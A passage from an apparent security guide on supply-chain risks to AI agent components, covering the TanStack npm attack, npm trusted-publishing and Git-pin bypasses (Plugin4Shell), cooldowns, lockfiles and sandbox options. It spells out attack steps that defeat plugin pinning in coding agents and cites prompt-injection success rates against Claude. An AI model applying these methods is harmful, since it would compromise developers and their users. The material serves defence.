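Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) lists two versions of each package, published a few minutes apart. The attacker never stole an npm password or a long-lived token. Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them, but the attacker published all the malicious versions within six minutes.

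The malware ran on installation and collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and GitHub tokens. It was also a worm and soon spread to more than 170 packages outside TanStack.

Outside researchers noticed the malicious versions within about 20 minutes. They were lucky that the malware had accidentally broken TanStack's tests; TanStack later acknowledged that the attack could otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer. Both release runs failed, but by then the packages had already been published with the stolen token. SLSA argues that an alert for any package published during a failed run would have caught this within minutes. Ordinary tools for verifying attestations don't check whether the run succeeded.

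Unlike most attacks on components, this one led to several confirmed losses. OpenAI disclosed that the attack affected two employees' devices and that the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories (Sharma, *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*). OpenAI found no evidence that customer data was compromised. At the security company CrowdSec, someone used a token linked to the attack to copy about 170 private repositories from a former employee's account (The Hacker News, *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026)). Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was also hit on 11 May, but its outside investigators found no evidence of tampering in public or production code.

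### Did the attestations meet Level 3?

Many reports said that the malicious packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations, which would mean that the highest build level had failed. SLSA disputes this. It says that the signatures were valid, but that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 and that the build service did not provide the isolation Level 3 requires. The attack depended on one build planting false entries in another's cache and on a build gaining access to signing secrets, both of which a Level 3 service must prevent.

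SLSA sets the levels, so its reading of the requirements deserves more weight than a news report's. Its claim that a Level 3 build service would have blocked this route follows from the definition, since a service that allowed the cache poisoning would not be at Level 3. But this doesn't help a buyer who has only a supplier's word that its builds meet the level. The buyer has to ask which build service the supplier uses and how that service keeps builds apart.

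Level 3 also would not have fixed the first weakness. SLSA doesn't cover whether a workflow's trigger is safe, and an attacker who can run code with a repository's privileges may find other things to steal. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own. This shifts some of the users' trust from each developer to whoever controls the shared workflow.

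TanStack has since removed the dangerous trigger and turned off its build caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* describes a June 2026 change to GitHub's build service that stops less trusted workflows from altering the cache that others share. GitHub also announced that it would block pull_request_target by default in public repositories from 2 December 2026, with some exceptions. The cache change closes the path the TanStack attacker took, but code that gets into a release job some other way can still reach the identity token.

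Maintainers can require human approval for releases through staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026. An automated build can submit a version, but nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. Since September, maintainers have also had to wait for npm's malware scan before approving (GitHub, *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026). With staged publishing, the stolen TanStack token could not have released anything without a maintainer's approval. However, the feature is optional, and it adds little protection if maintainers approve releases out of habit.

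### Other valid attestations that misled

Around the end of May 2026, attackers compromised Red Hat's npm packages by publishing from a throwaway branch, a parallel copy of the code within the repository. They did not need to alter a cache or touch the protected main branch, because trusted publishing accepted a workflow with the right filename on any branch (Proulx, 2026). The attestations accurately recorded the throwaway branch, but nobody checked that field.

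Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes how an attacker who can add a branch to a repository can get past npm's trusted publishing check. The attacker creates a file on that branch with the same name as the real release workflow. The repository and filename then match npm's records, and npm's default settings don't require a particular branch.

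The infected code generator in Endor Labs' report had ten malicious versions in August, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reported another case in September. These cases show that a valid attestation is poor evidence that a new version is safe. Provenance checks may still prevent some attacks, but nobody counts those.

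### The npm naming flaw

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a weakness in how npm's trusted publishing identified a project. GitHub gives each repository a permanent number, but people refer to it by a name made up of its owner and title. npm recorded only the name when a maintainer set up trusted publishing, and it didn't check the number included in GitHub's identity tokens.

The account name of a trusted publisher can later belong to someone else. Suppose a maintainer registers the repository alice/calendar as the trusted publisher of a calendar package, then renames her GitHub account. If the name "alice" becomes available, a stranger can claim it, create a repository called calendar and add a workflow with the expected filename. npm would then let the stranger publish new versions of Alice's package. Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package and repositories, and the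 resulting release had a valid attestation.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million downloads a month between them. Bloom researcher Golan Myers, quoted in The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), said npm relied on the name "at least until a version is first published from that repository". The flaw therefore mainly affected maintainers who had set up trusted publishing but never used it. Zorz's description could be read more broadly, as covering any package with a renamed repository. Bloom says its count excludes the popular names that GitHub retires when their owners give them up.

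Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but did not announce a fix until 2 October. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires unless the project publishes successfully within 48 hours, and the first publication ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say in its statement whether it also tied older configurations to permanent identities. Myers said that nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw. Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages (Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*), but that package may not have been hijacked.

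BoostSecurity Labs credits Tal Skverer with disclosing the underlying problem in February 2025. GitHub (2026) announced in April that it would add permanent numbers to the identities that its builds present to cloud services. The first version joined the account name and number with a hyphen. Since account names can also contain hyphens, an attacker could register a name that matched somebody else's name and number combined. GitHub withdrew the feature within about a day and later brought it back with a different separator.

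Skills that depend on abandoned repositories have the same weakness, usually without an attestation that could reveal the new owner.

### A checking procedure

An organisation has to compare a component's attestation with expectations it set beforehand. It can write these expectations down once per component and let software apply them to every installation, including those an agent makes without asking anyone.

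1. Find the real source. The address should come from the vendor's own website or documentation, because an impostor writes the registry page and can link it to a convincing repository. This step alone would have exposed both postmark-mcp and the cloned skills that TechRadar reported. Where possible, record the repository's permanent number as well as its name.
2. Require the expected source and builder. The attestation should match the recorded repository, build service, workflow file and release branch. Checking the branch would have caught the Red Hat releases. For a repository that has changed hands, the permanent number is the field that differs. None of these comparisons would have caught TanStack, where every field was correct.
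3. Compare the new version with earlier ones. If previous releases came from one repository and the latest comes from another, or has no attestation, somebody should ask the maintainer why. A first attestation also deserves a look, even though it seems like an improvement, because it is what a hijack through the naming flaw would have produced.
4. Ask for evidence of source review. The current version of SLSA includes a separate Source Track, which records who made a change, whether branch protection was on and whether the change met the project's review requirements. Requiring this evidence makes it harder to slip a malicious commit into a release, as someone did at Tensorlake. It would not have helped with TanStack, where the malicious code was in the cache and never entered the source code.
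5. Use an independent rebuild where the stakes justify it. Another party builds the component from the same source on its own machines, and the user installs that copy or compares the two. A rebuild of TanStack's packages would not have used the poisoned cache, so it would have been clean.

Checking a component by rebuilding it from source takes work, because a direct comparison requires a reproducible build, one that gives an identical file every time. Small things such as dates stored in the file can prevent this. A rebuild also reproduces any malicious code in the source, so the comparison will not detect it. Skills that contain only text and simple scripts are much easier to check, because a user can compare the installed folder with the original repository file by file.

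The first step is normally enough for a tier 1 application. In tiers 2 and 3, software can carry out the second and third steps for every component, with evidence of source review added for components that run beside publishing keys or customers' data. An independent rebuild is easiest to justify in tier 4. Few organisations can verify every attestation for every dependency themselves, so SLSA also provides for summaries, in which a trusted verifier checks the evidence and signs a single result. Users then depend on that verifier's judgement.

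Some legitimate components will fail these checks because they have no attestation. Commercial software often comes from private repositories. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, recommends that many projects publish from a maintainer's own computer with strong two-factor login, and calls this the most secure option today. It argues that automated build systems have more hidden parts that can go wrong, and TanStack is a good example. But publishing this way leaves users with no independent record linking the package to its source code. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a small, security-critical library with a few trusted maintainers. Users can still ask the maintainers for a hash through another channel, or build the package from source.

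### The effect on the risk estimate

Checking provenance reduces some causes of harm but not others, so a single percentage reduction shouldn't be applied to the whole estimate. The example below uses invented numbers for 100,000 components over a year. The first two rows add up to the 0.3% base rate for components that are malicious from the start, and the remaining rows allow for later interference. The check requires each component to come from the expected source and builder, and it stops an assumed nine in ten impostors and misused tokens.

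| Cause of harm | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious author publishing under their own account | 170 | 170 |
| Impostor posing as a known author | 130 | 13 |
| Tampering between the registry and the user | 10 | 0 |
| Stolen publishing token, used outside the project's build | 40 | 4 |
| Hijacked build or source repository | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 390 | 227 |

The check lowers the total by 42%. A content hash from a trustworthy source is enough to deal with tampering. The stolen-token row falls because a thief who has only the token can upload a package but can't make the project's build service attest to it. If the thief can also run code inside the build, as happened at TanStack, the case belongs in the last row, where the check has no effect.

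The benefit depends largely on who the author is. If a component claims to come from a well-known company, the chance that the company itself is malicious may be close to zero. Leaving out the first row for that reason, the check lowers the total from 220 to 57, about three quarters, and 40 of the remaining 57 are hijacks. If half of those are hijacked builds with clean source code, an independent rebuild could remove most of that half. If the user knows nothing about the author, verifying provenance does little to show whether the author is malicious, and the first row stays at 170 until somebody reads the code.

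## Controlling which version runs and when it updates

If someone examines version 1.4 of the calendar tool, checks its origin and accepts the remaining risk, that decision covers only version 1.4. Version 1.5 may contain code written after that decision. Pinning keeps the accepted version in place, and a cooldown controls how soon a newer one can replace it.

Agents tend to treat an approval as permanent. Li and colleagues describe how an approved skill can keep reading and writing files, downloading code and opening network connections without asking again. In December 2025, researchers used this lasting permission to run live ransomware through a skill. A useful approval therefore records the skill's exact version and hash, the versions of everything it depends on, and any outside address it takes instructions from. It can also include an expiry date.

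### Pins and lockfiles

Most software specifies a range of acceptable versions for a dependency instead of a single version. In npm's notation, ^1.14.0 allows 1.14.0 or any later version below 2.0.0. This makes it convenient to get bug fixes, but a new installation can also pick up a release published a minute ago.

Pinning an exact version number on npm is much safer than pinning a Git tag, because npm doesn't let anyone publish different content under a number that has already been used. In Git, a repository's owner can move branches and tags to different code, so pinning a skill or plugin requires the full commit hash, which identifies one saved state of the project.

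If only the component is pinned, its dependencies can still change. Suppose the calendar tool uses four packages, which in turn use others, for a total of 60. Pinning the tool fixes the version of only one of 61 pieces of software. A lockfile records the exact version and content hash of every package, including indirect dependencies, so it fixes all 61.

Lockfiles fail in a few common ways:

- The wrong command. npm install may rewrite the lockfile if the project's list of dependencies has changed. npm ci installs exactly what the lockfile records, or stops. An agent working unattended should use npm ci, and any change it makes to a lockfile should wait for approval.
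- Somebody else's lockfile. npm ignores the ordinary lockfile that a package's author used. If an agent starts an MCP server with npx, npm's command for fetching and running a package, an exact version number fixes the server but not its dependencies. Installing the server in its own folder, with its own lockfile, avoids this.
- A bad version in the lockfile. pnpm, an alternative to npm's installer, has optional rules for refusing suspicious releases. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, notes that pnpm 10 applies them only when it chooses a version, so a version already in the lockfile stays there even if the rules would now refuse it. Someone still has to compare the lockfile with new security advisories.

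### What can change under a pin

Users can't pin the version of a remote MCP server, but the agent can save the tool descriptions they approved and ask for approval again if the descriptions change. This detects new instructions in the descriptions, but the operator can still change what a tool does without changing its description. An application that can't tolerate this risk needs to run its own copy of the server.

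A local skill has the same problem if it fetches instructions at run time. AIR's landing-page skill never changed, but the website it referred to did. The user can save a copy of the documentation beside the skill and point the skill to it, so that the documentation changes only when the user changes it.

Unpinned dependencies are harder to notice. Suppose a skill's script requires a date-handling library, version 2.0 or later. A reviewer reads the skill on Monday, when the newest version is 2.3. On Thursday, an attacker steals the maintainer's password and publishes a malicious version 2.4. On Friday, the agent runs the skill on a new machine and installs 2.4, although the skill's files still match the hash the reviewer recorded. The security company SafeDep demonstrated this attack in January 2026, and Li and colleagues include it among their documented incidents. The remedy is to keep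 a lockfile for the script and review it along with the skill.

### Silent drift in the MCP registry

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often servers in the official MCP Registry change. It used a full copy of the registry, downloaded in August 2026, that listed 21,643 servers. For the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, it compared each version with the next, checking the description, the packages that contain the server, and the addresses of any remote endpoints.

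| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in the three fields | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | about 3,600 | 40.6% |
| Description reworded | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Remote endpoint moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

In this count, a change is silent if the meaning or destination changes while every identifier stays the same. Any reworded description qualifies, and rewording accounts for most of the total. The 370 servers that moved to a different host are more worrying because their users may now be sending data to another machine under the same server name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves are routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

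The count also misses changes to tool definitions, the descriptions and input formats that the model reads, because the registry doesn't store them. A server could rewrite all of its definitions without appearing in the table.

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers and found high-severity weaknesses in 11.1% of them. When he checked a sample of the scanner's findings by hand, only 56% were real, so he lowered the estimate to about 7.6%. The drift figures don't need that correction because they come from comparing registry records. Servers with silent drift had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. This is only a correlation and uses the uncorrected findings, but repeated changes to a listing are easy to detect and are a reason to look more closely.

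Of the servers that changed, at least half changed on the day they first appeared, and three quarters within a week. Some of these changes were probably publishers tidying up a first attempt. A reviewer can avoid wasted work by waiting until a new server is a week old, then reviewing and pinning its current version.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin without a check

In September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw in how Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI handled pinned plugins. These coding agents requested the pinned commit from Git but didn't check that they had received it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes the result as a bypass of the safeguard that organisations rely on after reviewing a plugin.

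The attack requires control of the plugin's repository, and works as follows:

1. A marketplace reviews a plugin and pins it to the 40-character hash of the reviewed commit.
2. The attacker creates a branch whose name is that same 40-character string, puts different code on it and makes it the repository's default branch.
3. The agent asks Git to check out the string. Git finds both a branch and a commit that match, and takes the branch.
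4. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports a clean installation of the pinned commit.

Gemini CLI fetched the right commit but then checked out a temporary label called FETCH_HEAD, so an attacker could redirect that checkout by creating a branch with the same name. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports a one-line fix that looks up the commit actually in the folder and stops if it differs from the pinned commit.

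A marketplace can't fully fix the flaw, because the mistake happens inside the agent. AIR says a marketplace can block the first variant by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, which rejects branch names that look like commit hashes. This doesn't block Gemini CLI's variant. AIR sells its own marketplace, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the vendors' responses support its account.

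| Agent | Response | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | The changelog lists a change to verify plugin checkouts |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported by late September | No changelog entry about verifying the commit |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring it and won't fix it | Google moved consumer users to another tool in June |

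Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September and found no security advisory from any of the four vendors or entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Users who wait for an advisory before updating would therefore have missed this flaw. The Claude Code fix was especially easy to miss because its release notes covered matters such as scrolling and dropped connections.

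Anyone who depends on a Git pin can check it independently by running `git rev-parse HEAD` in the plugin's folder, which prints the current commit if the agent has kept the Git data. A script can compare that commit with the approved hash before the agent starts. Keeping an approved copy in a repository that the organisation controls also prevents the plugin author from creating a misleading branch in it.

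### Axios: malicious for three hours

On 31 March 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library for making web requests. Both versions added a dependency that installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the machine. Users of both the current line (1.14.1) and the older one (0.30.4) were exposed. A Hacker News commenter, eranation, says the versions were removed about three hours after publication.

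Update bots can propose a malicious version to many projects within three hours. Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, looks for new versions and opens pull requests to install them. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 56% of the update schedules set in Dependabot configurations were daily. If daily checks are spread evenly around the clock, one in eight falls within any three-hour period. Out of 10,000 projects that use axios and check daily, about 1,250 would then have received a pull request for a malicious version.

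In the same research, other automation merged about 8% of Dependabot's pull requests without waiting for a person. At that rate, around 100 of the 1,250 would eventually be merged automatically, though not necessarily within the three hours. These figures illustrate the speed and are not a count of axios's victims.

The malware may run before anyone merges the update, because opening a pull request often starts the project's automated tests, which install the new version. Tanaka and colleagues found that popular projects without a cooldown typically took about 19 hours to merge a Dependabot pull request. Many teams that merged at that pace would have reached the axios update long after npm had removed the bad versions, but the delay would not have protected machines that ran the tests as soon as the pull request opened.

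A coding agent can pick up a new release sooner than Dependabot. If someone had asked an agent to add axios to a project during those three hours, an ordinary install command would have fetched the newest version. A cooldown in Dependabot's settings doesn't affect that command, so the agent's machine needs a cooldown in its package manager.

### How long to wait

Cooldowns were originally meant to prevent breakage. Renovate, another update bot, introduced one in 2019 because npm lets authors withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it, which could break projects that had already adopted it. Cooldowns meant for security are recent. Dependabot added a cooldown setting in July 2025, and Datadog Security Labs dates the equivalent settings in Yarn and pnpm to September 2025 and in npm to February 2026.

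Recommended waits range from one day to eight, and the evidence behind them varies in quality.

| Wait | Who uses or recommends it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | pnpm's default since version 11 | A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's sample |
| 3 days | Dependabot's default since 2026 | GitHub cites a review of 21 well-known incidents |
| 7 days | Most early adopters of Dependabot's setting | Common practice |
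| 8 days | Tassio | Detection times in GitHub's advisory database, combined with download figures |

Santos-Grueiro's evidence is the most detailed. He reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A seven-day wait would have kept out 40 of them, and the removal time of the remaining one is unknown. Those 40 were all removed within 2.5 days, so a three-day wait would have worked just as well.

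GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* argues that a three-day wait outlasts most such attacks without delaying updates longer than necessary. The 21 incidents it cites appear to be those in *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, an informal review that counted an attack as blocked if the bad release disappeared within seven days. On that basis, a seven-day wait would have blocked 11 of the 21 and reduced exposure in two more. The author picked incidents that developers were likely to have heard of and states that the review isn't a controlled study.

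The two results (40 of 41 releases blocked in Santos-Grueiro's study, 11 of 21 incidents in the informal review) are not directly comparable because they count different things and cover different attacks. Santos-Grueiro included only releases published with stolen credentials, while the informal review also covered long infiltrations, sabotage by maintainers and compromised build systems. A cooldown is therefore very good against an attacker who uses stolen credentials to publish something obviously malicious, but mediocre against well-known supply chain attacks as a whole.

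The popularity of a seven-day cooldown is weak evidence for choosing that length. Among 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, Tanaka and colleagues found 135 that had adopted a cooldown by the end of April 2026. They counted settings separately for each type of package, and 157 of the 244 general delays were seven days. The researchers caution that this doesn't make seven days the best choice. Many projects had added a cooldown in response to an automated checker, and Datadog's sample settings all use seven days, so some projects may have copied the number.

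Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, proposed eight days in a conference talk in October. His abstract reports significant security benefits and little or no harm to developers, but gives no figures for either. The advisory database he used is much broader than Santos-Grueiro's sample, but most of its entries can't be hijacks of established packages. GitHub published more than 6,500 npm malware advisories in the year to May 2026, while Santos-Grueiro counted 1,654 established packages attacked in about three and a half years. Malware in a new, obscure package may take longer to find. Tassio's use of download figures should reduce that effect, though the abstract doesn't show by how much.

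All of this evidence comes from ordinary packages, mostly on npm, and agent components may have fewer people watching them. The public warning about postmark-mcp came eight days after its first malicious release, so a seven-day wait would have ended one day too soon. If a skill has only a few dozen users, nobody may be checking it, and the user would gain more from comparing the old and new text than from waiting another week.

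A cooldown's exact rules matter as much as its length. pnpm's one-day default is loose and permits a newer release if no suitable version is old enough. A package that an attacker registered this morning has no older version, so the default lets it through. In pnpm 11.1.3 and later, setting the wait explicitly makes it strict, so pnpm refuses to install such a package.

### Malicious releases avoided, fixes delayed

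Waiting also delays fixes, which gives attackers more time to exploit any flaws they already know about. The best waiting period minimizes the total number of malicious releases installed and known flaws exploited.

Suppose 1,000 teams install every update immediately and together install 200 malicious releases a year. Each team also needs ten important security fixes a year, and each day a fix is delayed adds a 1 in 2,000 chance that someone exploits the flaw. Waiting one day then causes five extra incidents a year (1,000 × 10 ÷ 2,000). These inputs are invented, but the share of malicious releases that each waiting period keeps out comes from Santos-Grueiro's sample. The release with no known removal time counts as outlasting every waiting period.

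The last column assumes that teams install security fixes immediately if an advisory identifies them, and that four fixes in five have an advisory.

| Wait | Malicious releases installed | Flaws exploited during the wait | Total | Total if identified security fixes skip the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 day | 24 | 5 | 29 | 25 |
| 3 days | 5 | 15 | 20 | 8 |
| 7 days | 5 | 35 | 40 | 12 |
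| 8 days | 5 | 40 | 45 | 13 |
| 30 days | 5 | 150 | 155 | 35 |

Nearly all of the benefit of waiting comes in the first three days. Waiting longer only delays updates, because every release in the sample with a known removal time was removed within three days. The exemption for security fixes matters more than whether the wait is three, seven or eight days.

With the exemption in place, extending the wait from three days to eight causes five extra incidents. The extension is worthwhile only if it keeps out more than five of the 200 malicious releases, or 2.5%. The known removal times in Santos-Grueiro's sample suggest it wouldn't. But the postmark-mcp case suggests the share might be higher for agent components, so a longer wait is easier to defend for them. Waiting longer also makes more sense if a malicious release would do far more harm than an exploited flaw, as it might on a machine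 with publishing keys.

### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

Some developers object that a cooldown works only while other people don't use one. If nobody installs a release for three days, nobody becomes infected and raises the alarm, so the malware might not be discovered until the fourth day.

If everyone waits before updating, the delay's value depends on who usually discovers malicious releases. Security companies scan new releases as they appear, and outside researchers noticed the malicious TanStack versions within about 20 minutes. Postmark-mcp was exposed by a monitoring program rather than by a customer whose email had been stolen. These checks still work when everyone else waits to update.

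The objection is partly right, though. Some malware reveals itself only on particular machines or in real use, and fewer early installations mean fewer chances to see it. The concern has also become more practical because popular tools now delay new versions by default, whereas fewer than one project in ten used to choose a delay. An organisation with a tier 1 machine can help by installing new versions there immediately, with fake credentials, and watching what they do. This also gives the organisation a warning before the wait ends elsewhere.

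### Attackers who outlast the wait

An attacker who knows that users wait seven days before updating can write malware that stays inactive until the eighth day. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors or sabotage. In March 2022, the developer of the npm package node-ipc added code that overwrote files on computers in Russia and Belarus, and it went undetected for eight days, according to JFrog's *N-Day Hijack*. The malicious code in another npm package, event-stream, remained in place for more than two months.

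However, an attacker who delays the attack risks being caught before it starts. Scanners that read code without running it can find a dormant payload as well as an active one, and each day of delay gives someone another chance to notice it. If the attacker used a stolen password, the maintainer may also spot the unfamiliar release. Many attackers will prefer to steal quickly from people who install updates without waiting.

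Longer waits are a poor way to block the rest. Blocking event-stream would have required waiting more than two months, and in the example above even a 30-day wait leads to far more incidents than a three-day one. A better approach is to keep the wait short and limit what a malicious component could do.

### An update rule for each tier

No study has tested a full update policy for agents, so these rules rest on judgement as well as on the evidence above.

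| Tier | Ordinary updates | Security fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disposable | Automatic. The package manager's default wait is enough, and a machine used for early warning needs none | Automatic |
| 2. Personal | Exact versions and a lockfile. Automatic after a strict three-day wait for packages, eight days for skills and MCP servers | Immediately, if an independent advisory names the fixed version |
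| 3. Shared | Exact versions, hashes and a lockfile. After eight days, a person reads the changes and approves the new version | The same review, but on the day of the advisory |
| 4. Critical | Only from an internal store of approved copies. Every new version gets a full review and a test, after at least eight days | Switch off the component or block access to the flaw at once, then review and test the fix without the wait |

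A remote MCP server can't meet the requirements for tiers 3 and 4 unless its operator commits to fixed versions that the user can verify. Otherwise, the organisation should run its own copy or treat every connection as one to an unreviewed component.

The exception for security fixes needs limits, because an attacker can also describe a release as urgent. The advisory should come from a source the release's publisher doesn't control, such as GitHub's advisory database. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* states that Dependabot's security updates skip the wait automatically. Package managers may not make that distinction, in which case someone has to add the exemption by hand.

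An exemption should also name one exact version, as the axios attack shows. pnpm has an optional rule that rejects a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of earlier releases. The rule blocked axios 0.30.3, which the maintainers had published by hand. A team that responded by exempting every version of axios would also have admitted 0.30.4, the attacker's release in the same version line. Santos-Grueiro found 290 public repositories that exempt whole packages from this rule.

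Some fixes ship without an advisory, as the Claude Code fix for Plugin4Shell did, so updates to the agent program shouldn't be held until they are labeled as security fixes. In tiers 1 to 3, they can be installed after three days, even where plugin updates are held longer, because an outdated agent may fail to enforce the pins on everything else.

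## Limiting what a component can reach

Pins, cooldowns and provenance checks make a malicious component less likely to run, but not impossible. Isolation reduces the damage if one does run. A calendar tool that can't read the developer's publishing token can't steal it, no matter who wrote the tool or how the malicious code got in.

The model also sometimes fails to resist hostile instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The rate rose to 5% or 6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. If an agent calls a component often, the component's author can make many attempts.

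### Six kinds of boundary

Every program gets access to files, memory and the network through the operating system's kernel. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of that kernel the confined program shares with the rest of the machine. The table lists sandboxes roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Boundary | How it works | Shared with the host | Cost | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system permission rules (Seatbelt, Landlock, bubblewrap) | The kernel checks each request against a list of allowed files and connections | The kernel, and all files the rules don't hide | 6 to 30 ms to start | Anything the rules allow; flaws in the kernel |
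| Container (Docker) | The program gets its own view of files, processes and the network | The kernel | About 300 ms to start; a database ran about a quarter slower | Folders the user shares with it; flaws in the kernel |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | An extra program answers the container's requests in the kernel's place | The kernel, but only through that program | About 200 ms to start; 2 to 5 ms per new connection; 20% to 40% overhead on sequential file reads | Shared folders; flaws in gVisor |
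| WebAssembly | Code runs inside a language runtime and can use only the functions that the host passes in | The runtime and the kernel beneath it | Someone must compile the component for it, which rules out many existing packages | Every function passed in; flaws in the runtime |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The program gets a kernel of its own | The processor, and the software that runs the virtual machine | 100 ms to a few hundred to start | Shared folders; open network connections |
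| Separate hardware | The component runs on another computer | Only the network and any shared accounts | A second machine to buy and maintain | Everything on that machine and every account signed in there |

Most of the start-up times come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026). Wang and Zheng benchmarked only Docker and Sandlock, their own sandbox based on permission rules, and the other times are approximations. The figures for gVisor's connection and file overhead come from *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare. The models there take 500 to 3,000 ms to answer, so a few extra milliseconds per connection hardly matter.

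A stronger boundary isn't necessarily slower. Wang and Zheng report that Firecracker starts in a third of the time Docker takes, although *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system that runs each agent job in its own Firecracker virtual machine, reports a start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. It also isn't always clear which boundary is stronger. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) regards containers as weaker than small virtual machines, but says that Seatbelt, the rule system built into macOS, is harder to rank because the comparison depends on which threats the user has in mind.

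The start-up delay matters most for short commands. An agent that runs 40 of them a minute would spend 12 seconds starting Docker containers, compared with a quarter of a second for Sandlock. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) used a set of small snapshots prepared in advance to cut start-up delays by a factor of 3 to 22 and total running time by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3. An MCP server usually starts once per session, so even a virtual machine adds less than a second. Speed is therefore a poor reason to choose a weaker boundary for an unreviewed server.

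Inconvenience is a bigger obstacle. Fewer than 40% of the coding-agent users in Prasakis's survey ran their agents in a sandbox, and respondents complained about awkward file sharing and difficult setup. He recruited the 68 agent users largely through his own contacts and his university, and he treats the result as anecdotal. For companies, a separate problem is that their security software can't monitor activity inside virtual machines. Anthropic's customers raised this problem with Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that runs code in a virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve its event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

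### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have built-in sandboxes that use operating-system rules, but their defaults differ. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* from June.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The working folder and a temporary folder | The working folder and temporary folders |
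| Network access for sandboxed commands | None until someone or something approves the domain | Off |
| MCP tools | Local servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access | Calls need approval if the tool's description marks them as destructive |

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but local MCP servers and hooks run outside it, so turning it on would not confine the calendar server. To put all of them behind one boundary, a user has to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. The server is then inside the same boundary as the agent and may be able to reach the agent's credentials.

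An agent that uses a virtual machine may still run its components outside it. Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, broke when the virtual machine was updated, and sometimes needed programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user chooses to install.

Misconfiguration can also remove the protection without anyone noticing, since Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start.

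### Blocking install scripts

Before version 12, npm ran a package's install scripts as soon as the package arrived, often before anyone had looked at the code. npm 12, released on 8 July 2026, runs these scripts only if the project explicitly allows them (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*).

GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains how to build the list of exceptions. A developer lists the packages that have install scripts, approves the trusted ones, and saves these choices in the project's package.json file. An agent that can edit this file can approve a script itself, so changes to the list should require a person's approval. npm 12 also refuses dependencies from Git repositories or other web addresses by default. Previously, a Git dependency could replace the Git program with its own and run code even with install scripts turned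 off.

Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* (2026) estimates that ignoring install scripts would alone have prevented most of the major npm attacks of 2025. It also warns that this can break packages that need to compile or download something during installation. Ignoring install scripts doesn't limit what a component can reach once it runs. The protection is likely to weaken now that it is the default, because attackers have more reason to put their code in the package itself, as the MemOS attacker did.

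### Limiting outgoing connections

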